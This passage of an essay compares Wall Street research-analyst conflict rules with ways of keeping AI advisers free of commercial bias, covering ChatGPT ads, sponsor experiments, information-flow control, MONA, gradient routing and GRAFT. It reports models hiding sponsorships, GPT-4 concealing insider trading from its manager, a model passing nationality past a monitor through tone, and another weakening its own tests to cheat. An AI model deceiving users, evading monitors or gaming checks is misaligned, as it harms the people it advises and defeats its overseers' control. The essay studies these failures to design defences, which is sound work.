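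Levitt's best evidence comes from research on ratings. Larocque and her co-authors found that affiliation bias fell sharply at the sanctioned banks but persisted at banks bound only by the industry rules. However, their data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, so the study cannot show whether the newer rule works better. It also cannot isolate the effect of chaperoning.

The years from 2016 to 2025 are a better test, because all the banks had to follow Rule 2241 but only some were also under the settlement. If the settlement banks were still less biased than the others in those years, Rule 2241 was probably not a full substitute for the settlement. If affiliated analysts at the former settlement banks become more favourable relative to those at other banks after the termination, the lost safeguards probably mattered.

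A lack of change in the first few years would be weaker evidence. If the sanctioned banks' culture or training changed, as the unbiased ratings of their newer analysts suggest, the new habits could last for some time after chaperoning ends. Banks may also keep their old procedures voluntarily. The law firm Simpson Thacher told clients in *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that it expected the practical effect to be limited because Rule 2241 contains many of the same obligations.

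On the available evidence, the SEC had good reasons to replace a 2003 court order with a rule it could update, but much weaker grounds for assuming that Rule 2241 protected analysts equally well without mandatory chaperones. It could have asked FINRA to add a narrower chaperoning requirement to the rule, for example one that applied only when bankers discuss a company they hope to win as a client.

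### FINRA reviews the remaining rules

Rule 2241 may itself become looser. In 2025 FINRA asked for comments on how its rules affect companies raising money, and SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, proposed several changes to the research rules. SIFMA's *Form Meets Function* (2025) recommends replacing some detailed disclosures with a standard statement that the firm may do business with the company the report covers or own its shares. Firms would add details only when they judged a conflict material. The standard statement would share the main weakness of Addendum A's front-page warning, which was that it was the same on every report.

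SIFMA also wants to remove the requirement to disclose pay linked to banking revenue, because Rule 2241 already bans paying analysts for banking. The disclosure is redundant if the ban covers every such link, but if it covers only an analyst's own contributions, readers have no other way to learn about a bonus that rises with the bank's underwriting revenue. Other proposals, such as letting firms replace a required line graph of share prices with an electronic link, would make little difference to conflicts.

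Lofchie would go further and cut back or eliminate the rules on how banks pay analysts and choose which companies to cover. He argues that research is good for markets and that regulation discourages it. But these rules address the incentives behind the original scandal, and loosening them could produce more research because banks could again use it to win deals.

FINRA held a roundtable on the research rules in January 2026. FINRA (2026) reported that its board discussed possible amendments on 3 and 4 June, but they were not among the four proposals it approved at that meeting. In its agenda of 12 October, FINRA said it aimed to "streamline rules consistent with applicable statutes" and was still gathering views. It had not filed a proposal with the SEC and gave the timetable only as the fourth quarter of 2026 "and following". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits how far FINRA can loosen the rules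 on supervision and pay, but it does not require a chaperone.

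## Keeping conflicting information away from an AI adviser

An analyst who does not know which companies the bankers are trying to win as clients cannot favour those companies on purpose. The information barrier in Addendum A was meant to keep analysts from finding out. A company that offers an AI adviser (an AI model whose recommendations people act on) can try something similar by keeping information about its own commercial interests out of what the model reads.

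### What the barrier assumes

A bank's barrier works only if analysts and bankers have separate memories, so that analysts don't automatically know what bankers learn. The bank also has to know which side has the interest that could distort the advice. The two sides must communicate only through channels the bank can close or supervise, such as meetings, phone calls and email.

A language model holds information in its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves in every conversation. The context is the text the model receives in one session, including the owner's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. It is gone when the session ends, unless the owner's software carries part of it into a later session.

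| The barrier needs | In a bank | In a model's context | In a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | Yes, different people | Yes, if nothing carries over between sessions | No, every session uses the same weights |
| A known interest on one side | Yes, banking fees | Yes, if the owner keeps commercial documents apart | Unclear, because training mixes many sources |
| Channels the owner can close | Mostly | Yes, all text arrives through software | Only before or during training |

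An AI adviser's context is in some ways easier to protect than an analyst. A banker can phone an analyst at home and leave no record, but everything that enters a model's context passes through software that can keep a copy. An auditor with those copies could read exactly what the model received before it recommended a product.

A model's weights contain no such record. Training data that include news from 2026 probably contain articles about which AI companies sell advertising, perhaps including the model's own developer. Leaving the subject out of the context does not remove anything the model learned from those articles.

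### How OpenAI separates advertising from answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising had reached more than 40 countries and was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The company therefore earns money from businesses that want to sell to the people ChatGPT advises, much as the banks earned fees from the companies their analysts rated.

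OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, also promised that OpenAI would not accept money to influence an answer.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and usually appear below its response, with a label. By default the model has no access to them. A user who wants to discuss an ad can select "Ask ChatGPT", which shares that ad with the model. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, it can draw on that conversation in later sessions, so the ad may return to the model's context.

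The ad system, however, reads the current conversation, including the model's replies, and also uses past chats and memory if the user has left personalisation on. It has its own language model, which interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auctions among advertisers, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. A bank with the same arrangement would let its bankers read all the research but keep their client list from the analysts.

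That arrangement should stop a particular advertiser from affecting a particular answer through the context, but OpenAI still has a more general incentive. Because the ads match the conversation, a model that brought up products more often would create more opportunities to sell advertising, even if it never favoured one brand over another. OpenAI could train such a model without showing it a single ad. The company's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness rules this out, but keeping the ad systems separate does not enforce that promise, because the promise is about training.

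OpenAI also controls only some of the text that reaches a model. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies outside tools that place advertisements in the results they return to AI models. Those results enter the model's context, so the advertisements reach the model even if its owner keeps its own ads out.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can see whether the ads are labeled and where they appear. People with some technical skill can also inspect the data that reaches their browser. AI Beat (2026) describes an investigation that found ads arrive as separate structured items in the same data stream as the answer. This fits OpenAI's account, but browser data can't show what the chat model received on OpenAI's servers.

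Researchers have started to audit the system from outside. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on a study by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, who created 91 simulated accounts and held more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. Accounts that appeared to belong to lower-income people were more likely to receive ads. Testing whether advertising changes the answers would require a different study.

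Auditors could run that study using the choice OpenAI gives people on the Free plan, who can turn off ads in return for fewer messages and features. They could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, then count how often the answers named advertisers' products. A consistent difference would be strong evidence against OpenAI's commitment. Finding no difference would be much less informative, because if training had biased the model towards large advertisers, both groups of accounts would receive the same biased answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the related point that users cannot audit the answers without access to the training data or to OpenAI's later adjustments of the model.

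Counting product names would also miss some kinds of influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) ranks types of influence by how hard they are to detect. Product mentions are the easiest. Favourable descriptions of a whole product category and nudges towards a purchase are harder, and gradual changes in what the user wants are the hardest.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures indicate whether users believe the answers are independent, and in 1999 people also believed that much of Merrill's research was independent. OpenAI could provide better evidence of independence by letting an outside auditor inspect a random sample of contexts and the instructions its trainers used to judge answers. The separation may become harder to maintain, because OpenAI plans to explore "more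 native ways" for businesses to interact with users inside ChatGPT.

### Models with a sponsor in their instructions

Experiments have measured how models behave without the barrier, when their context contains their owner's commercial interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions named airlines that paid the site a commission and encouraged the model to favour them, without requiring it to. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much.

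The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, amount of reasoning and type of user. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward particular airlines cannot explain the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

| Model | Share of trials in which it recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
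| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The models were doing what the site's owner had asked, as a shop assistant might, but the user had asked for a recommendation and had no way of knowing about the owner's request. A second experiment tested whether models would mention it. The user asked to book a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor, and GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time. When models raised the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average.

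Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in these replies. The bias was in which flight the model chose and how warmly it described that flight. Someone checking the facts in each reply would have found nothing wrong, and the same was true of Merrill's opening report on GoTo.com.

The researchers also varied the commission, at 1%, 10% or 20%, and the user's wealth. They fitted this formula to each model's choices:

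log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the user's cost, and γ is its sensitivity to the owner's earnings. If the sponsored flight costs $750 more, the middle term is −0.15β for a user with $5,000 and −0.005β for one with $150,000. A model with a high β would therefore steer poorer users to the cheaper flight and give much less weight to the extra cost for richer ones.

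Most models' recommendations changed with the user's wealth, but the size of the commission had an inconsistent effect. Some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate. Still, the result suggests that the bias came mainly from telling the models which airlines were sponsors. An owner that removed the commission rates from a model's instructions but left in the list of partners would probably leave most of the bias in place.

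*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average (ranging from 17% to 81%), and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the averages fell to 1% for the ten and zero for the OpenAI models. The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side before the model recommends anything.

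This defence is easy to use, but it depends on the user thinking to ask, just as bank customers had to think to read the independent research. It also helps only when a better product is available to compare. In another test, a user described financial distress to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 out of 1,000.

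Maier and colleagues also found that an audit of this kind can easily go wrong. They used a second language model to classify the replies, but at first gave it too little room to finish its reasoning. It returned no verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. In another early version, the classifier had access to the tested model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

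The table covers models that people were using in late 2025. Developers have released several generations since then, so the percentages may not describe current systems. They varied so much between models that an owner would need to test each new model before trusting it with a list of sponsors.

### Withholding information or telling a model to ignore it

An owner can withhold its sponsors' names from the model, or supply them and tell it not to let them affect its advice. Addendum A used both methods with people. The firewall withheld information from analysts, and the rule on coverage required banks to disregard banking revenue their managers knew about.

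Wu and colleagues tried something close to the second method by adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though often still more than the instruction allowed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. With extended reasoning off, Claude 4.5 Opus became much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight whether the instruction favoured the customer or the company.

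So the same sentence had opposite effects on different models. An owner who relies on an instruction has to measure its effect, and do so again after each update. Withholding the sponsors' names is more dependable because a model with no information about the sponsorship would have little reason to prefer a flight at twice the price.

An earlier experiment used inside information, the original reason for barriers in banks. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and co-authors at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. Schneier on Security's *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* lists the pressures they applied: a manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, the model's search for safer trades failed, and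 a colleague predicted a falling market. Another employee then gave the model a tip about a very profitable trade, but said the company would not approve of using it.

GPT-4 made the trade anyway and consistently hid the real reason from its manager. It had both the tip and the warning in its context, and the warning did not reliably stop it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens today. Later results with GPT-5.1 suggest that better models had not automatically solved the underlying problem as of late 2025. Those models stated the facts correctly but often left out the sponsorship.

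The tip reached GPT-4 in an ordinary message from a colleague. A barrier that covered only the owner's instructions would have let it through. An owner has to consider everything an AI adviser reads, including emails, shared documents and search results.

Withholding information also has drawbacks. A model that cannot see the ad below its answer cannot warn the user that the product is a poor choice. It also cannot disclose a conflict it has no information about, so other software has to. OpenAI's ad system adds the "sponsored" label itself, which seems wise given how often models in the experiments left out the disclosure.

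Some information is both useful and compromising. A travel assistant needs the list of flights, but if the list has a column of commission rates, someone must remove that column first. Deleting a column from a table is easy, but it is much harder to remove the compromising parts of a long email in which a hotel manager describes the rooms and mentions the hotel's partnership with the booking site.

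### Brewer and Nash's rule

An owner with many clients needs a general rule for who may read what. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the practice of financial firms into a mathematical rule that a computer could enforce. Its example was a market analyst who advises companies and must not use one client's secrets to help that client's competitor.

"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" sorts files by client, and sorts clients into "conflict of interest classes" whose members compete with one another. A person may open a client's file if they have already read that client's files, or if they have read nothing from any client in its class. Suppose a firm advises Bank A, its rival Bank B, and an oil company. An analyst who has read no files may open any client's files. Once she reads one of Bank A's files, she may still open the oil company's files but not Bank B's.

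| File the analyst asks for | Clients whose files the analyst has read | May the analyst open it? |
|---|---|---|
| The oil company's | None | Yes |
| Bank A's | Oil company | Yes, an oil company and a bank do not compete |
| Another of Bank A's | Oil company, Bank A | Yes, it is the same client |
| Bank B's | Oil company, Bank A | No |

In symbols, let x stand for a file's conflict class and y for its client. A person may open file r only if, for every file c the person has already opened, either x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r. Access therefore depends on which files the person has already opened. If our analyst had opened Bank B's file first, the rule would have blocked access to Bank A's. Under the military secrecy rules of the time, access depended instead on how a document's classification compared with the clearance the reader already held.

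The rule sets a minimum number of people a firm needs. Suppose n clients compete with one another. Once someone opens a file from one of them, the rule bars that person from the others' files, so each person can serve at most one of the n clients. Serving all of them therefore takes at least n people. Two rival banks need two analysts, and either analyst can also work for the oil company. Even n people may not be enough, because if both analysts open Bank A's files first, nobody is left for Bank B.

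Confidential information can also pass between competing clients through a third client's file. Suppose one analyst reads the files of Bank A and the oil company, and another reads those of Bank B and the oil company. The first analyst could copy Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, where the second could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that a person may write to a client's file only if that person cannot read confidential information about any other client. This is very strict, since an analyst who can read both Bank A's files and the oil company's could write to neither.

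The rules exempt "sanitized" information, which is disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it concerns. Brewer and Nash assumed that good disguises were possible and left to others the problem of readers guessing the company. That assumption looks weaker when the reader is a language model, which may recognise a company from a few details about its size, region and recent results.

### Separate sessions as separate readers

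Brewer and Nash insisted that a reader means a human being. If the computer counted one person's two programs as two readers, that person could open Bank A's files in one and Bank B's in the other, and would remember both.

An AI session that has read Bank A's files passes nothing to a fresh session of the same model that reads Bank B's, so each session can count as a separate reader for information in its context. This separation is cleaner than having two colleagues in one building, who may talk to each other, and it is much cheaper. Under Brewer and Nash's rule, a firm with 20 competing clients would need at least 20 analysts, but it could open 20 sessions of one model in seconds.

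The separation fails if sessions can leave information for each other. ChatGPT can use saved memories and past chats in new conversations, though users can avoid this with Temporary Chat. AI agents may also keep notes in a shared folder, which has the same effect as the oil company's file. A session working for Bank A can write something there that a session working for Bank B later reads. The owner would have to give each client its own folder or apply the rule about writing.

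Shared weights are a deeper problem, because starting a new session does not clear them. Brewer and Nash assume that nobody has read anything at the start, so every entry in their table of who has opened what begins as "no". A new session's context meets this condition. But if the owner has trained the model on Bank A's conversations, the entry for Bank A should be "yes" from the start of every session. If the training included both banks, every session has broken the rule before it opens a file.

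The rule applies no matter how much a model retains of a document from its training, just as it applies no matter how much an analyst remembers of a file. A model may retain little of any one document, so the practical risk could be small. The simplest protection is to keep confidential client files out of training, because nobody can easily check afterwards which facts the weights contain.

Brewer and Nash wrote their rule to protect secrets, but the pressure on analysts before 2003 mostly didn't involve any. The rule could be adapted by treating the owner's sales information and the user's request for advice as if they belonged to competing clients. A session that has read the list of sponsors would then be barred from writing the recommendation. OpenAI describes a roughly similar arrangement for its advertising, in which one system chooses the ads and another writes the answer.

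Separate sessions would still share any preference that training had put in the model's weights. If training has made a model too favourable to its owner's partners, a user who asks again in a new session will probably get the same recommendation and may take it as confirmation.

### Tracking which data reach which action

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, email and payments. Separate sessions are less suitable for agents because their work often consists of combining information from different sources. Security researchers have adapted an older method for agents, called information-flow control, which labels data, tracks the labels as a program runs, and blocks actions that would break a rule.

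*SPA* (2026) distinguishes two purposes the labels can serve. Confidentiality rules stop sensitive information from reaching people who should not have it, the kind of leak at issue in the 1966 Merrill Lynch case. Integrity rules stop unreliable information from influencing important actions, which is closer to keeping a banker's wishes out of a stock rating. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that an agent can do harm because of what influenced it, even when its output looks harmless.

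FIDES, a system from 2025, labels an agent's whole context. Suppose an agent booking a hotel reads the customer's private calendar and then a web page that anyone could have edited. The label now marks the whole context as confidential, because of the calendar, and untrusted, because of the page. Before each use of a tool, FIDES checks this label against the tool's policy. It would block a post to a public website, because the post might reveal the calendar. It would also block a payment if the policy required payments to be based only on trusted information. *SPA* extends the tracking across separate requests to the same agent, so that labels carry over from one task to the next.

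Nobody can yet follow a label through a model. A spreadsheet formula uses only certain cells, but any word in a model's context might affect any word it produces. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains, a careful system must assume that every output carries the labels of every input. After a few steps everything has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

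Suppose an AI adviser operates under a rule that no text labeled "sponsor" may influence a recommendation. Once one sponsored search result enters its context, every recommendation it could make carries the label, including the honest ones. The system must then either block them all or send the question to a new session without that result in its context. Tracking labels this coarse can reveal that a barrier has failed, but the remedy is still to withhold the information.

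Researchers are trying to make the tracking finer. One approach gives the model a placeholder instead of the data. The model might write a plan to sort HOTEL_LIST by price and show the first five, and ordinary code would carry out the plan without the model reading the hotels' descriptions. A system called CaMeL similarly separates the steps an agent takes from the data it handles, so text on a web page is less able to redirect the agent. This separation suits a task like sorting by price, but it is less suitable when the customer wants to know which hotel sounds pleasant, because a model then has to read the descriptions.

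*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each source contributed to an output. An owner could then allow a recommendation that sponsored text had barely influenced, though someone would have to decide how much influence is acceptable. Many small influences below that limit could still add up, just as UBS analysts' changes to a price target could when each was less than 10%. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that current systems can slow agents down considerably, and that overcautious labels can make agents unusable.

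*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that labels should be enforced by code that the agent cannot influence, because an attacker can talk a language model out of following a rule. It criticises FIDES for leaving enforcement to the model, although *SPA* describes FIDES as checking and blocking tool calls by their labels. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses code to track which records the agent has seen and to decide when a check is necessary. A language model then judges whether the outgoing text reveals anything from those records, even in paraphrase, so the protection still depends partly on a model's judgement.

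All these methods track data that enters an agent while it works. They cannot isolate a preference that training left in the weights, because a label for that preference would apply to every output the model produces.

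## Separating an AI adviser's training signals, and checking it with another model

Training can give an AI adviser a preference for its owner's products even if no session mentions the owner's interest. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, people or software score them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This score, the training signal, works much like an analyst's bonus, so scoring an adviser on sales is like tying an analyst's bonus to deals.

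Scoring the adviser on users' approval creates a different problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that models trained on people's ratings can learn to tell users what they probably want to hear. For example, a user who already wants an expensive holiday may give the adviser a high rating for agreeing.

### Why a small bonus can still matter

Linking analysts' pay to a very large bank's overall results made the gain from any one deal too small to matter much. A small incentive may not be as safe for an AI adviser, because some training methods rescale the scores, which can magnify it.

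GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (answer's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model gives four equally good answers to a question about flights, each worth 1 point, and the two that name a sponsor get an extra 0.01. The average is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the sponsored answers have an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. A bonus of a full point would produce the same advantages, because the average would be 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5. Even a small bonus therefore decides which of several equally good answers training favours, though it matters much less when the answers differ in quality.

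In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to answer simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point, and on questions about colour, each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" earned a small bonus of 0.1 points. The model came to use "indeed" and "actually" often, although the words added nothing to the answers.

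An owner that wants unbiased advice should therefore leave sales out of the score altogether. The settlement's pay rule suggests what else to separate.

| Addendum A's rule for analysts | A counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Bankers have no say in pay | Sales staff do not write the scoring instructions or choose the examples |
| No link between pay and banking revenue | Scores ignore purchases, commissions and advertising clicks |
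| Pay may depend on the whole firm's results | Scores might reflect how often users come back, which is riskier |
| Managers write down the criteria and the basis for each decision | The owner keeps the instructions and a sample of scored answers |
| An independent committee reviews the process every year | An outside auditor checks the instructions and the sample |

Records of an AI adviser's training scores could be more complete than a bank's records of analyst bonuses. A bank manager could leave the real reason for a bonus off the form, but a training program uses the scores it receives, and the owner can save every score. The people or models who assign the scores may still favour a well-known partner, so the owner should also hide from the scorers which products earn it money.

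### Scoring each step without its consequences

Advice often takes several steps. An adviser selling travel insurance might ask what worries the user, explain the options and then recommend a policy. If the owner rewards a sale at the end, ordinary reinforcement learning also gives the opening question credit for the sale. The adviser could learn to ask questions that frighten people, even if each question looks reasonable.

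Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method to break this connection, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It changes what training tries to maximise at each step:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The overseer, a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what happens. The overseer would give the insurance adviser's opening question a high score if it seemed likely to help the user choose, whether or not the user then bought anything.

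Under MONA, the owner still chooses what to reward. If the owner rewards a sale at the final step, the final recommendation will still favour a sale. For the adviser to ignore what its side gains, the owner must both remove sales from the score of every step and stop later results from affecting the scores of earlier steps.

### A message that the monitor missed

One experiment in *MONA* resembles a failed information barrier. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A second copy of the model read the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

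The researchers built the data to reward the use of nationality. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, but whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Score on loan decisions | Higher than possible without nationality | About the best possible without nationality |
| Penalty from the monitor, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
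| Effect of changing only the nationality | Performance fell sharply | Almost none |

The model trained in the ordinary way passed nationality from one step to the next through its tone, without using any forbidden words that a chaperone could have caught. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The summary was favourable when the application described her as Welsh, but it presented the same finances as a cause for concern when the only change was to describe her as English.

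The evidence does not support the conclusion that the monitor taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still passed the information on through its tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment does show that a clean report from a monitor is poor evidence that no information got through. A much better test is to change one fact and check whether the decision changes. An auditor could test an AI adviser this way by changing which company is the sponsor.

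The approval must not depend on results. In another version, the researchers scored each summary by the quality of the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. An owner would make the same mistake if it let its overseers see whether the user bought the product before they scored the conversation.

This seems to conflict with Addendum A, which tied part of a lead analyst's pay to accuracy, but the two approaches suit different kinds of result. One analyst usually has little lasting influence on a large company's share price, so the price is a fairly independent test of the analyst's advice. An AI adviser has much more influence over whether a user buys a product or reports being satisfied. Its owners could reasonably score its forecasts against later events it cannot affect, and leave purchases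 and satisfaction out of the score.

### What MONA costs

In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA did not get the extra score that came from using nationality. This was intended, but the owner of a commercial adviser trained the same way would have to accept a corresponding loss of revenue.

MONA can also keep a model from learning good strategies. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who did not understand the move would not have approved it, so a model trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. This loss is probably acceptable for an adviser in most cases, since somebody should usually be able to explain a good recommendation to the user.

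A model can score lower in training and still do better work. In a programming experiment, a model wrote tests for its own code and then wrote the code. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and got a high score for poor programs. When trained with MONA, it scored lower, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had not written.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most bad behaviour in other ways. MONA also has a serious gap for advice, because it removes the incentive for multi-step plans but cannot stop a model from flattering a user in a single reply. If the overseer likes a wrong answer, MONA rewards it. Many people ask an AI adviser one question and act on the answer, so the quality of the scoring matters more for them than whether training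 optimizes across several steps.

### Confining knowledge to part of a model

Separate scores still change the same weights. A developer could go further and try to build a barrier inside the model, so that what it learns from commercial material stays in a part the developer can remove.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). For each piece of text, training calculates how to change the model's weights to improve its predictions. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, depending on what the text is about. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version that an owner could apply to an adviser as follows.

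| Training text | Main part of the model | Removable part |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as commercial | Does not change | Changes |
| Labelled as neutral | Changes | Switched off |
| No label | Changes | Changes |

After training, the owner deletes the removable part. If the method worked, the model then predicts much as it would if it had never been trained on the commercial text.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), they directed what it learned from 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of the network. They later deleted that part. At first, the deletion worsened the model's predictions of ordinary educational text more than its predictions of hazardous biology. The researchers repaired the model with a little more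 general training, then gave it two biology examples to see whether the knowledge came back.

| Increase in prediction error | Hazardous biology | Ordinary educational text |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after deletion | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After repair and two biology examples | 0.182 | 0.032 |

After the repair, the error had risen almost six times as much for biology as for ordinary text. The increase for biology was nearly as large, 0.171, when the researchers left out the 20 words themselves, so the deleted part had also held related knowledge. But the two subjects had clearly shared some parts of the model, because deleting one did so much damage to the other.

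Later versions separated knowledge more cleanly. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a removable part. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate the mistakes of a real labelling system. One run included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the removable part, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the main part. In their largest model for this test, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

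Cloud and colleagues call the likely explanation absorption. Once the removable part has learned some Spanish from labelled text, it also helps predict unlabelled Spanish, so the main part has less to learn. An owner that failed to label some of its marketing material might therefore still confine most of what the model learned from it to the removable part.

The barrier also resisted attempts to undo it. After deleting biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues needed 350 steps of further training to restore the knowledge, compared with 50 after a standard method of making a finished model forget. Training with the barrier took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. These models had at most 254 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial adviser.

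*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 5 billion parameters with several removable modules, one for each subject. When half the data had no labels, the method reduced a model's knowledge of the subjects to be removed to what 60% of normal training would produce. Ordinary filtering, which left out only the labelled data, reduced it to 85%. The modular method therefore removed much more than filtering did, but the removal was far from complete.

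Developers may also be able to add such a barrier later. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to move hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", parts of a network that switch on only for some inputs. Training on hazardous text changes only the chosen experts, and the other experts are trained on general text with the chosen ones left out.

All these studies tried to remove knowledge of a subject, but an adviser needs to know about the products it recommends. A hotel's brochure may contain useful facts about the rooms and exaggerated praise. Confining the whole brochure to the removable part of the model may mean losing the facts along with the praise when that part is removed. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap this much. They also did not test whether the separation survives later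 training on instructions and human ratings, when approval could teach an adviser to flatter.

### Confining what a bad score teaches

Ward and colleagues came closest to separating a model's training signals. They accepted that a training score may reward the wrong behaviour and tried to confine what the model learned from such mistakes. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an answer as bad, training changes only the set to be deleted. Other answers change both sets. In the main experiment, they also used separate programming problems to train the set they meant to keep.

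GRAFT was tested on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using number puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write a short program to check its answer. It got full marks if the answer passed that check, so it could cheat by weakening the check. The monitor detected when the model replaced the check with one that any answer would pass, but missed every other kind of cheating.

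| Training method | How often the model cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Most attempts |
| Penalty when the monitor detected cheating | About 26%, in a way the monitor could not detect |
| Two added sets, without directing the changes | About 22% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | Almost never |

The penalty stopped the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model was still rewarded for cheating that went undetected. UBS's 10% threshold for reviewing price targets had a similar effect, with analysts making more changes just below 10%. An owner that penalised openly promotional answers could likewise end up with an adviser that promoted products more subtly. Under GRAFT, the monitor never changes the score, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection.

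On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model trained with GRAFT solved about 16 percentage points more after deletion than before training. But in other experiments, models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with penalties, partly because useful skills can end up in the set for deletion. GRAFT can also fail if undetected bad behaviour has little in common with what the monitor flags. For example, if the monitor flags exaggerated praise, GRAFT might not correct an adviser that never mentions a cheaper rival.

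Ward and colleagues also chose tasks where they knew penalties would fail, and used monitors with simple, predictable blind spots. Their results show that a developer can sometimes remove what a model has learned from a bad score, but not how well this would work for slanted advice, which is much harder to recognise than a rigged check.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Gradient routing relies on labels, so someone has to recognise at least some of the data that teaches the unwanted behaviour. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest this may sometimes be impossible.

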